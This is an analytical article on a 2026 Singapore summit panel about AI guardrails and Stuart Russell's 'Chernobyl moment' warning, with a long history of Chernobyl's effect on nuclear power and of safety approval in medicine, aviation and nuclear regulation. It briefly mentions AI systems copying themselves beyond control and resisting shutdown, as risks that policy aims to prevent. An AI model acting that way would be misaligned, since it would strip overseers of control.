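# The ATxSummit 2026 warning that AI safety cannot wait for a "Chernobyl moment"

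## The panel in Singapore and what it warned of

ATxSummit is an annual, invitation-only technology conference in Singapore hosted by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital economy. It is the main event of Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), a larger technology fair that IMDA organises with the events company Informa. The sixth summit took place on 20 and 21 May 2026 at the Capella hotel on the resort island of Sentosa. IMDA expected more than 4,000 leaders from over 50 countries, according to PR Newswire's *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future* (2026).

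On the second day, five speakers discussed how to keep AI safe. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compared a possible AI disaster to the April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and urged governments and companies to act before such a disaster happens. He had been making the comparison for months, but usually in a different form, which would need different evidence to confirm or refute.

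The session, "Building AI's Guardrails: A House of Trust", ran from 11:00 to 11:55 on Thursday 21 May, according to the schedule in ATxSG's *Video On Demand* (2026). Guardrails are the rules and technical limits that keep AI systems from doing harm. The organiser's description, ATxSG's *Building AI's Guardrails*, said guardrails were already moving "from theory to enforcement" and that the panel would consider whether they could keep pace with the technology.

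Grace Chng (2026), in *Governance, trust and the rise of agentic AI*, recalled that two years earlier the talk had been of smart cities and digital transformation. In 2026 almost every session turned to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot might only suggest a flight. Chng's examples range from booking appointments to working with other AI systems without any one person overseeing the work as it happens. The most capable agents run on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being a frontier model within months as more capable ones appear.

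Pre-release testing means testing a model or an agent before customers can use it. The method is fairly simple for a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The tester supplies an input and scores the output. Agents are harder to test because they change their surroundings and then have to act on the changed surroundings. An agent can take thousands of steps over 20 or 30 hours, according to the panellist Ya-Qin Zhang in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, and a list of test questions does not cover a run that long.

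### The speakers and what they proposed

The moderator, Denise Wong, is an assistant chief executive of IMDA, the host agency, where she is responsible for data innovation and protection.

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He wants AI companies to be required to supply evidence that their systems are safe enough for use, as companies in medicine, aviation and nuclear power are.

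Karan Bhatia, Google's global head of government affairs and public policy, argued that AI moves too fast for traditional governance. He called for constant contact between regulators and industry, including shared intelligence on threats. Google would have reason to like that arrangement whether or not it made anyone safer, since it gives the company access to officials while they work out the rules. The idea may still be a good one, because officials depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models and need contact with them to learn it.

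Elham Tabassi directs the AI and Emerging Tech Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She is a measurement specialist who previously worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where she led the writing of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. She said that the evidence from current testing is thin, so developers should build governance in from the design stage and keep gathering evidence after release.

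The most concrete proposals came from Zhang, the founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. He asked governments to ensure that AI-generated content is labeled, to register AI agents, and to prevent uncontrolled self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers.

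Rebecca Finlay is chief executive of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Google and several other technology companies founded in 2016. She suggested that organisations decide how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes of its task, whether its actions are reversible, and what access it has.

Computer Weekly presents the five as broadly agreeing that AI needs governing and that the remaining question is how quickly. Their agreement is real but fairly shallow. Russell's rule would stop a developer that cannot produce the evidence from releasing its product. Bhatia's idea is for regulators and companies to keep talking, which does not in itself let the regulator say no. The article records no argument between the two men about this.

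The proposals also address harms of different sizes. Finlay's three factors would help a firm decide whether an agent may issue refunds without a clerk's approval. A badly supervised refund agent could cost that firm a lot of money, but it would not cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell meant accidents that would change how whole societies regard AI, and the developers of frontier models matter far more for those than the firms that buy access to the models.

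### A safety panel at an investment event

Singapore wants to be a centre for AI, and it used the summit week to say so. On 20 May, the day before the panel, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) signed an agreement with OpenAI. The company committed more than S$300 million (about US$234 million) and promised to open its first applied AI lab outside the United States, which is to grow to more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. *OpenAI is opening its first overseas AI lab in Singapore* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Google also announced a national AI partnership with the Singapore government. Bhatia's employer had therefore become an official partner of the moderator's government shortly before the two of them discussed guardrails on the panel.

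The reporter Alfred Siew (2026), in *In Singapore, a tough balancing act in the rush to lead*, wrote of an "inevitable awkwardness" that any outsider would feel on walking in. Larger-than-life posters billed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "luminaries". Hours before the doors opened on the first day, Meta had dismissed 8,000 employees, 100 of them in Singapore. Siew's complaint was about jobs rather than accidents, and he found the talks on guardrails often illuminating. But the awkwardness extends to safety, because the agency that convened the panel was also courting investment from companies whose products the panel had come to discuss.

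Josephine Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, gave the government's answer to this three days before the panel, at a separate conference on AI safety. Teo said that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it will compete on trust. She argued that hospitals, banks and public services will hand important work to AI only if they are confident that the systems are reliable and secure. She therefore presented safety as a selling point, "not viewed as a brake on innovation".

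That is a sensible argument for a small trading country, and it probably covers most everyday uses of AI, but it is less helpful in the cases Russell worries about. A government hardly needs to insist on a precaution that makes a product more attractive. The decision is hard when a precaution would delay a product or send an investor elsewhere, and a policy that treats safety and innovation as mutually reinforcing gives little guidance then.

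Singapore has limited direct power over AI development, because it can set conditions on the AI used in its hospitals and banks but cannot stop a laboratory in California from training a new model. Teo acknowledged that a small number of companies and countries hold much of the world's advanced AI capability, and that countries like Singapore may come to rely on systems they cannot fully inspect. According to Siew, the national strategy is to be a place where companies test and deploy AI, not to develop frontier models.

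The audience was friendly to the technology, too. Chng called the attendees "largely AI optimists", reasoning that they would not otherwise have come. She also described standing-room-only sessions and a crowd whose main questions were about trust and accountability. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of modern AI and, like Russell, a prominent pessimist, spoke at the summit about existential risks. Still, a speaker who wanted to persuade a mostly optimistic audience had good reason to talk about what its members stood to lose.

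### Russell's warning and its earlier versions

Russell began from the principle that "without safety, there are no benefits". He said a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster would draw a response from society at large as well as from regulators. People would say "shut it down", and the trillions of dollars now going into AI would be wasted. Computer Weekly quotes his advice: "Don't wait for Chernobyl… Take steps now before it's too late."

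Someone who thinks talk of human extinction is nonsense can still accept the argument, because it is about financial losses caused by an angry public. An investor might come to favour safety rules on those grounds alone.

By a Chernobyl-scale disaster, Russell means an AI accident grave enough to turn society, and not only regulators, against the technology. The term sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Elsewhere he has suggested some candidates, including large cyberattacks and a coordinated trading attack on financial markets that sets off a global recession. If he is right, the public would react to such events much as it did to Chernobyl.

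In the earlier versions, Russell attributed the comparison to the chief executive of an AI company, whom he declined to name. He said in late 2025 that he had spoken to the executive, who feared a machine running amok but thought his company could not slow down because its rivals would overtake it. In the executive's view, only government could end the race, by insisting on effective regulation. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes Russell as saying that the executive did not expect this to happen "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster".

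By February 2026, in New Delhi, the remark had become starker. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that one chief executive thought the scenarios so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (*"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Russell's own recommendation, which was less fatalistic, was that governments look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each kind of harm. In the same month he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026).

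Russell explained the reasoning behind "best case" more fully in a podcast interview, which Nathan Gardels wrote up in the summer of 2026 in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. Russell described the chief executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If one company announces that it will release nothing more until it knows how to control its systems, its investors dismiss the chief executive, its rivals carry on, and the world is no safer. So every company continues, including those whose leaders would rather stop. Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both declared in 2026 that they wanted to stop, provided everyone else did.

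An outside authority could make them all stop at once, but the unnamed executive expected governments to stay out until a disaster forced them to act. On that assumption, either a Chernobyl-scale disaster happens and governments step in effectively, or they never step in and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows. The first outcome is the "best case" only in the sense that it is better than the second.

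The executive's ranking of the two futures holds only if there is no third. There would be a third if a government acted on a warning shot, an incident that shows a danger is real but does limited harm. His whole argument therefore depends on his forecast of how governments behave, and running an AI company does not make him an authority on that.

Russell is the only source for the remark in these accounts, and he does not name the executive in any of them. The wording also varies. In one version, regulation would require a disaster, while in the others a disaster is the best outcome available. Ordinary retelling could explain the difference, or Russell may have drawn on more than one conversation. Both men had reasons to like the story. Russell campaigns for regulation, and saying that only government can stop the race gives an executive an excuse for staying in it. None of this makes the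 remark unlikely, and it fits what Russell reports Amodei and Hassabis as saying in public. But it is a second-hand report of one person's opinion, which makes it weak evidence of what governments will do.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The executive and Russell used the same phrase to make different points. The executive claimed that governments will not act until a disaster happens. Russell warned the panel's audience in Singapore that a disaster would bring a shutdown that destroys the benefits of AI and the money invested in it.

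Either claim could be true without the other. Governments might do nothing until a disaster and then pass strict rules under which the industry carries on and even prospers. Or they might act early, fail to prevent an accident, and face a public that wants AI gone.

The two claims also don't fit together well. The executive called a disaster the best case because he expected it to lead to effective regulation, but Russell warned in Singapore that the reaction would go well beyond regulation. If Russell is right, the executive's best case would probably put the executive's own company out of business. An investor at the Capella could not be expected to accept that outcome, but someone who mainly fears human extinction could, since they would rather see the industry shut down than humanity die out. This may be why Russell can repeat both claims without seeing a contradiction.

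The claim that governments will not act before a disaster is already false if taken literally. The panel's organisers described guardrails as moving into enforcement, and Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testers of AI systems. The narrower claim worth testing is that governments with power over frontier AI developers will not, before a disaster, impose rules strong enough to hold back a developer that wants to go ahead. A serious warning shot is the natural test because it gives those governments a reason to act while the harm is still small.

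The claim about a shutdown has a different weakness, since it is true by definition if "Chernobyl-scale" means grave enough to turn society against AI. It is uncertain how bad an accident would have to be, how long the anger would last and how many countries would share it. Bhatia warned on the panel that if countries adopt very different rules, companies may shift their activity to those with more favourable ones. A public that demanded a shutdown in one country might therefore only move the work to another, in which case much of the investment would survive. Computer Weekly reports no support from Russell for the prediction that all of it would be wasted, beyond the comparison with Chernobyl, so the prediction depends heavily on what the 1986 accident did to nuclear power.

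## What the Chernobyl accident did to nuclear power

The world had 363 working nuclear reactors in 1985, the year before the Chernobyl accident, and 441 when Makarin, Qian and Wang wrote *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024). So nuclear power did not go through the public shutdown that Russell predicted for AI. But the number of reactors, which had climbed steeply until the mid-1980s, rose slowly afterwards, and most of the slowdown was in democracies. Researchers disagree about how much of it the accident explains.

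### The accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drove the reaction. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and produced more heat and steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. In normal operation other effects outweighed it, but not at low power with most of the control rods pulled out.

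Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators push them into the core to slow the reaction. The RBMK's rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes a worse fault. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with water underneath. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, so the emergency shutdown briefly made the reaction there stronger.

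On 25 April 1986 the staff were preparing to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power the cooling pumps until backup generators took over. At two in the afternoon they disconnected the emergency cooling system, and the reactor ran without it for the next eleven hours. Just before half past midnight its power collapsed to 30 megawatts, far below the 700 planned for the test, for reasons that investigators never settled. Xenon, a by-product that suppresses the reaction, had built up in the core. Even with almost every control rod raised, the crew could get the power back up only to 200 megawatts, and they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead.

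The test began shortly after 01:23. As the turbine slowed, so did the four pumps it was driving. More of the water boiled and the reaction sped up. Then the emergency shutdown lowered the control rods, which probably made a dangerous power surge catastrophic. Explosions blew off the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid and the roof above it, and the wreck released radioactive material for more than a week.

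The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling nearby residents. It admitted the accident publicly on 28 April, after air monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. GZERO Media (2026) judges that the cover-up shattered public faith in glasnost, the government's promise to be more open.

Soviet engineers had received several warnings. An accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975 and a fuel failure at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had exposed weaknesses in the design, and in 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. According to the IAEA report, the common view was that the fault mattered only in conditions that would never occur.

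All three were warning shots, and the authorities did very little about them. That fits the forecast of Russell's unnamed chief executive, who expected governments not to intervene until a disaster. But the Soviet regulator was not independent, and the state kept accidents secret from its own engineers, so the operators at Chernobyl never learned what had gone wrong at Leningrad. The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to how more open governments behave.

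### How many people it killed

By August 1986 the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths and the evacuation of 135,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Estimates of the eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to more than 200,000.

The figure of 4,000 comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. According to the WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), the Forum's scientists had attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation by mid-2005. They predicted that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people (emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas) would eventually die from it.

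Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, objected that this leaves out the hundreds of millions of people in Europe and beyond who received very small doses. The standard assumption in radiation protection is that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even when the dose is tiny. On that assumption, she multiplied the total dose to everyone exposed, 465,000 person-sieverts (the average dose in sieverts times the number of people), by 0.057 cancer deaths per sievert. This gave about 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000. A 2006 study led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis made the same assumption but covered only Europe, and estimated 16,000 deaths by 2065.

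The UN's scientific committee on radiation declines to make this calculation because it considers the uncertainties at low doses unacceptable. It does report more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, 15 of which had been fatal by 2005. It attributes a substantial portion of the cancers to contaminated milk (UN Information Service, *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident*, 2011).

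Counting patients will not settle the matter, because about a quarter of the 600,000 would die of cancer anyway and the predicted increase is around 3 percent of that. *Cancers after Chornobyl*, a study that followed residents of contaminated districts in two Ukrainian regions, found 450 thyroid cancers between 1990 and 2016, compared with about 348 expected, but no overall excess of solid tumours.

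The estimates above 200,000 come from a 2009 book by the biologist Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors. Gronlund reasonably discounts it, since it is hard to tell how they compiled their material and they concede that some of it falls outside Western scientific protocols. The other figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups of people. The best guess for the worldwide toll is in the low tens of thousands, if the assumption about small doses is right.

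Even that toll is fairly modest for an accident that frightened a continent. The Forum called the effect on mental health the largest public health problem the accident created. About 350,000 people eventually had to move, and many who stayed in the affected areas came to believe that radiation had doomed them. These effects support Russell's choice to define a Chernobyl-scale disaster by the public's reaction. An AI accident that killed few people could still cause a huge reaction if it displaced many people or left a danger that people couldn't see.

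### What governments and operators changed

The IAEA's director general was in Moscow by 9 May, and experts from its member states met in Vienna that August to hear the Soviet account. The Soviet delegation blamed the operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed this explanation while stressing how much their own reactors differed from the RBMK. Both sides had something to gain from this explanation, since the Soviet Union had more RBMKs to run and Western companies had reactors to sell.

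The IAEA's advisers did not shift most of the emphasis to the reactor's design until 1992. By then they had learned that several of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the rules did not forbid running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though they should have. The advisers still thought the crew had acted badly, above all in improvising a new test on an unstable reactor.

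The same advisers had coined the term "safety culture" in their first report, in 1986. It means, roughly, that managers, designers and regulators, as well as operators, treat safety as a priority in its own right. The advisers said it was missing throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, whose regulator could not resist pressure for production.

In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other lets states ask for help in an emergency. In 1989 the companies that run nuclear plants set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members inspect one another's plants and share reports of what went wrong. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a treaty on how they regulate their own plants, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges members to maintain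 a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Members review one another's reports every few years, but the treaty has no penalties.

The Soviet Union kept its RBMKs in use. According to the IAEA, every one received a first round of upgrades between 1987 and 1991, including 80 to 90 extra absorbers in the core and changes to the rods. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

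The executive who called a disaster the best case expected effective regulation to follow, but the record after Chernobyl is mixed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear incidents, found that they became significantly less frequent after the accident. The reforms did much less about the rare accidents that account for most of the losses, and in 2011 a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

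### What happened to reactor construction

About 20 new reactors came online each year in the 15 years before the accident, but five years after it the average had fallen to four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. The change varied widely by country.

Italy comes closest to what Russell described. In a referendum in November 1987, almost 80 percent of voters chose to repeal three laws that helped the nuclear programme. None of the questions asked whether to close the existing plants, but Italy had closed them all by 1990. Opposition was already strong before the accident. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) recounts that an anti-nuclear motion won nearly half the votes at the Communist Party's congress two weeks before Chernobyl, and suggests that leading politicians may have seized the chance to drop a programme already in serious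 trouble.

Elsewhere in Europe the anger had less effect. In Finland the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent, yet the country later built another reactor. In Sweden the anti-nuclear Green Party entered parliament in 1988. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that the party did better where more fallout had landed, even when earlier views on nuclear power were taken into account.

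France had 43 reactors in 1985 and later operated 58. Japan had 54 when the tsunami hit Fukushima. China has become the main builder, with about half of the reactors begun worldwide since 2008. Even Ukraine returned to nuclear power. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, much of the force behind the country's huge anti-nuclear protests in 1989 came from anger at Soviet rule. After independence, Ukraine was poor and needed the electricity, and reactors now supply more than half of its power. The Kennan Institute remarks that the countries nearest to Chernobyl seem least deterred by its memory.

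The strongest evidence that the accident caused the slowdown comes from a study by Makarin and colleagues. They compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. On average, growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7. In the other 19, the simplest comparison shows no fall, but adjusting for income or for each country's own trend gives a fall of about 0.3. Multiplying the average fall by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 "missing" reactors, nearly as many as the world has today.

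That number is suspect because the researchers counted reactor openings, and reactors take years to approve and build. Even China's fast recent projects needed four to six years, so decisions made well before the accident determined whether most reactors could open in 1988. A sudden break in openings in 1986 looks like the delayed result of a lack of orders in the 1970s. The comparison also has no control group, since every country experienced Chernobyl at the same time, so the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s would be counted as effects of the accident. It also assumes that the boom would otherwise have lasted another 38 years.

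Their evidence on politics is better because it compares people within one country. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after Chernobyl, and mainly on close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power much more often from 1987, while members sponsored by other unions did not. The miners had just lost a bitter strike against a government that saw nuclear energy as a way to reduce the need for coal.

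So in these two countries, at least, groups that stood to gain from public fear strengthened its effect. It is hard to say whether any groups would do the same after an AI disaster. No single industry competes with AI as coal competed with nuclear power, but unions whose members had lost work to AI might act as the miners did.

Makarin and colleagues also estimated the harm from the coal and gas that countries burned instead. Using satellite data, they measured how much air pollution fell in the nearest city after a nuclear plant started up. They used an existing index to convert the change into life expectancy, then multiplied it by the population affected. They estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life and that the 389 plants that were never built would have saved 318 million. They warn against taking the total literally, partly because their pollution data begin only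 in 2001. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), the index is on the high side, but the conclusion that Chernobyl killed far more people by slowing nuclear construction than by radiation is almost certainly correct.

If each of the 27,000 deaths in Gronlund's estimate shortened a life by 20 years, radiation took 540,000 years of life in all. Air pollution would still have taken more, even if the estimate for it is 500 times too high. So even if Chernobyl stopped only a small fraction of those 389 reactors from being built, the reaction to the accident probably did more damage than the accident itself.

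After democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and on average their fleets became older and riskier than those of other countries.

### Cost, demand and Three Mile Island

American utilities were cancelling reactors years before the Chernobyl accident. They had ordered too many. In 1974 the US government projected that by 2016 the country would need as much electricity as 3,000 large reactors could generate, but 500 would have been enough, according to Scientific American. Reactors also turned out to be very expensive to build.

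On 28 March 1979, equipment failure and operator error partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident injured nobody, and people in the area received on average less radiation than they ordinarily get from their surroundings in two days. But it still turned opinion against nuclear power, and the United States licensed no newly proposed plant for about 30 years.

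About 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the industry was already in trouble. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, accept the figure but point out that utilities had abandoned only three reactors in mid-construction before the accident, and abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Giving up a half-built plant means writing off money already spent, so it is a stronger sign of a changed outlook than dropping a plan. These abandoned plants are also the clearest case in this history of the waste that Russell warned about.

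Poberejsky and Gex compare the United States with similar countries and estimate that it would have had about 200 more reactors without Three Mile Island. Makarin and colleagues extrapolate from the earlier trend and estimate that it would have had 173 more without Chernobyl. These must be largely the same reactors. The 1986 accident could not have prevented a plant that the 1979 accident had already prevented, so the two estimates cannot both be fully right. Slower growth in demand would also account for some of the loss.

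The earlier date is more convincing for the United States. The country had 90 working reactors in 1985 and 104 in 2005 because utilities were finishing plants they had started long before. Counting only working reactors therefore hides the damage, which is probably why Three Mile Island seems to have had so little effect in the data that Makarin and colleagues use.

Cost and fear are hard to separate, though. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in US states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants did not. Regulators often changed their requirements during construction, when redesign is most expensive. A utility that dropped a reactor because of its cost may therefore have been reacting indirectly to public opposition.

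Chernobyl probably ended nuclear power in Italy, hurt it in much of western Europe, and confirmed a decline that was well under way in the United States. Russell is right that a disaster can do lasting damage to an industry, but the nuclear record does not support his prediction that all the investment would be wasted, because most of the reactors running in April 1986 kept running, many of them for decades.

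Three Mile Island also counts against the chief executive's claim that governments need a disaster before they act. It was only a warning, but the American authorities responded so strongly that the industry's defenders still complain about the response. They could respond that way because the United States already had a nuclear regulator with the power to refuse a licence.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

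A reactor stands in one place and has one operator, who can shut it down. (At Chernobyl the attempt to do so made things worse because of a design fault, which engineers later fixed.) An AI model can be harder to shut down because it is a file that can be copied. Its developer can run thousands of copies in data centres around the world, and if the developer has published the file, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded. A government that wanted to remove a dangerous model from use might not know where those copies are.

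Customers also hardly notice when other sources of electricity replace nuclear power. Italy still had enough electricity after it closed its reactors, partly because it imported power from France, where most electricity is nuclear. A hospital or bank that had built its work around AI agents would notice at once if they stopped, and would lobby against a ban. This dependence makes a complete shutdown of AI less likely than one of nuclear power was, but it would also make a shutdown more harmful.

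Competition between countries is another reason not to wait for an accident. After 1986 the democracies mostly stopped building reactors, and construction moved to other countries, eventually largely to China. AI development would probably relocate faster after a similar accident, because developers don't need to build facilities in each country they serve.

All this suggests that the technology would survive an AI Chernobyl. But Russell was warning investors about their money, and public anger can close a market even if the technology survives. Developing frontier models resembles nuclear power much more than using them does. It requires very large data centres with identifiable sites, owners and electricity connections, and a government can refuse to permit them. Frontier developers also need customers, insurers and lenders, any of whom might back out after a disaster.

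AI investors are more exposed to a freeze on new development than the utilities were. A finished reactor can earn money for half a century, so its owners could live with a ban on new ones, but a frontier model may be out of date within months and the chips that run it within a few years. A freeze on new models that left existing ones alone, which is roughly what happened to reactors in the United States, could therefore destroy much of an AI company's value. As with ageing nuclear plants, people could also go on using older models that were less safe than the ones the freeze had prevented.

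Some commentators prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, looks for lessons in how people thought about the bomb during the Cold War. That comparison better suits the race described by the chief executives Russell cites. It helps much less with his warning in Singapore, because governments owned the weapons and did not sell them to the public, so an angry public had no consumer market to close.

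The political scientist John Mueller objects to the alarm itself. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares current fears about AI with a century of confident predictions that did not come true, including Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear third world war. These cases show that eminent people can be certain and wrong, but a list of false alarms leaves out the disasters that experts had ruled out. Chernobyl was one of these, and even the engineers who knew about the faulty control rods in 1983 were confident that there would be no disaster.

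## Making developers prove safety before release

Soviet RBMKs kept running after 1983 because nobody had shown that their faulty control rods would cause an accident. Russell wants the opposite rule for AI, with "the onus on the developer", as quoted in Computer Weekly, to show that a system is safe before release. Zhang advised governments to learn from aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, though his own proposals were narrower.

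Russell uses "burden of proof" to mean the duty to show that a system is safe enough. Giving this duty to developers makes them pay for the evidence. It also keeps a product in the laboratory when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier models, whereas the product would go on sale if critics had to prove danger. Licensing is the strictest version, under which no one may build or sell a product until a public authority has approved it.

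Russell has another reason to want this rule for AI. He told NDTV that the chief executives building the technology see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. Regulators would not approve a drug if its maker believed that about it.

### How three industries approve products

The United States began requiring proof of drug safety after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test the medicine. A 1938 law made manufacturers submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking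 for better data. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs work.

So American lawmakers tightened the rules after a disaster that had mostly happened in other countries. This is only weak evidence against the chief executive's forecast that governments wait for a disaster, because thousands of families elsewhere had already suffered one.

A company now tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before asking to try it on people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 volunteers. Up to several hundred patients receive the drug in phase 2, and roughly 300 to 3,000 in phase 3, where researchers usually compare them with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Most drugs fail along the way. FDA staff then review the full record and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency has no single limit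 on acceptable harm, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the risk of catastrophic failure. Before an airline can fly a new model of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its consequences. A catastrophic failure is one that would probably kill many people and destroy the aircraft. Under American and European guidance, each such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it.

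Regulators derived that figure from the accident record. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set the target for all system failures together at one in ten million per flight hour. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

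An American company that wants to build a nuclear reactor submits a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission's staff check it, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and members of the public can contest it at a hearing. The traditional route requires one licence to build the plant and another to run it, though a company can now apply for both at once.

In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals it had been drafting since Three Mile Island. Under these goals, the risk that a reactor accident will kill someone living nearby should be no more than a tenth of a percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For everyday use, the NRC uses a simpler benchmark, which is that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

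With 441 reactors in the world, that goal would permit one damaged core about every 23 years. The real record is worse. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This shows that an industry can have detailed safety calculations and still have accidents more often than its regulators would accept. It does not show that American plants miss the goal, because most of those reactors were outside the NRC's control.

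### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Suppose a product goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. When *p* is small, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

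When 3,000 patients take a drug in a phase 3 trial and none suffers liver failure, the trial shows with 95 percent confidence that the drug causes liver failure in fewer than one patient in 1,000. If ten million people later take it, up to 10,000 cases would still be consistent with the trial.

Showing that an aircraft's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours of flight without a failure. That is 342,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. Any change to the design would restart the count.

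Manufacturers get around this by analysing the design. For example, a control system might have three separate channels, any one of which can fly the aircraft. About 3,000 clean hours of testing can show that a channel fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is less than one in 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a billion. Engineers have not observed that rate but inferred it from a practical amount of testing and an argument that the channels fail independently.

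A developer's safety argument can be wrong. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, and its designers thought the loss of all three so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and fragments cut the lines of all three systems. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died.

Software is harder still, because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. It fails in situations its programmers handled incorrectly, and three copies of the same program will all fail in the same situations. The aviation industry's main software standard therefore doesn't require developers to estimate a failure probability. For the most critical programs, they have to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise every decision in the code.

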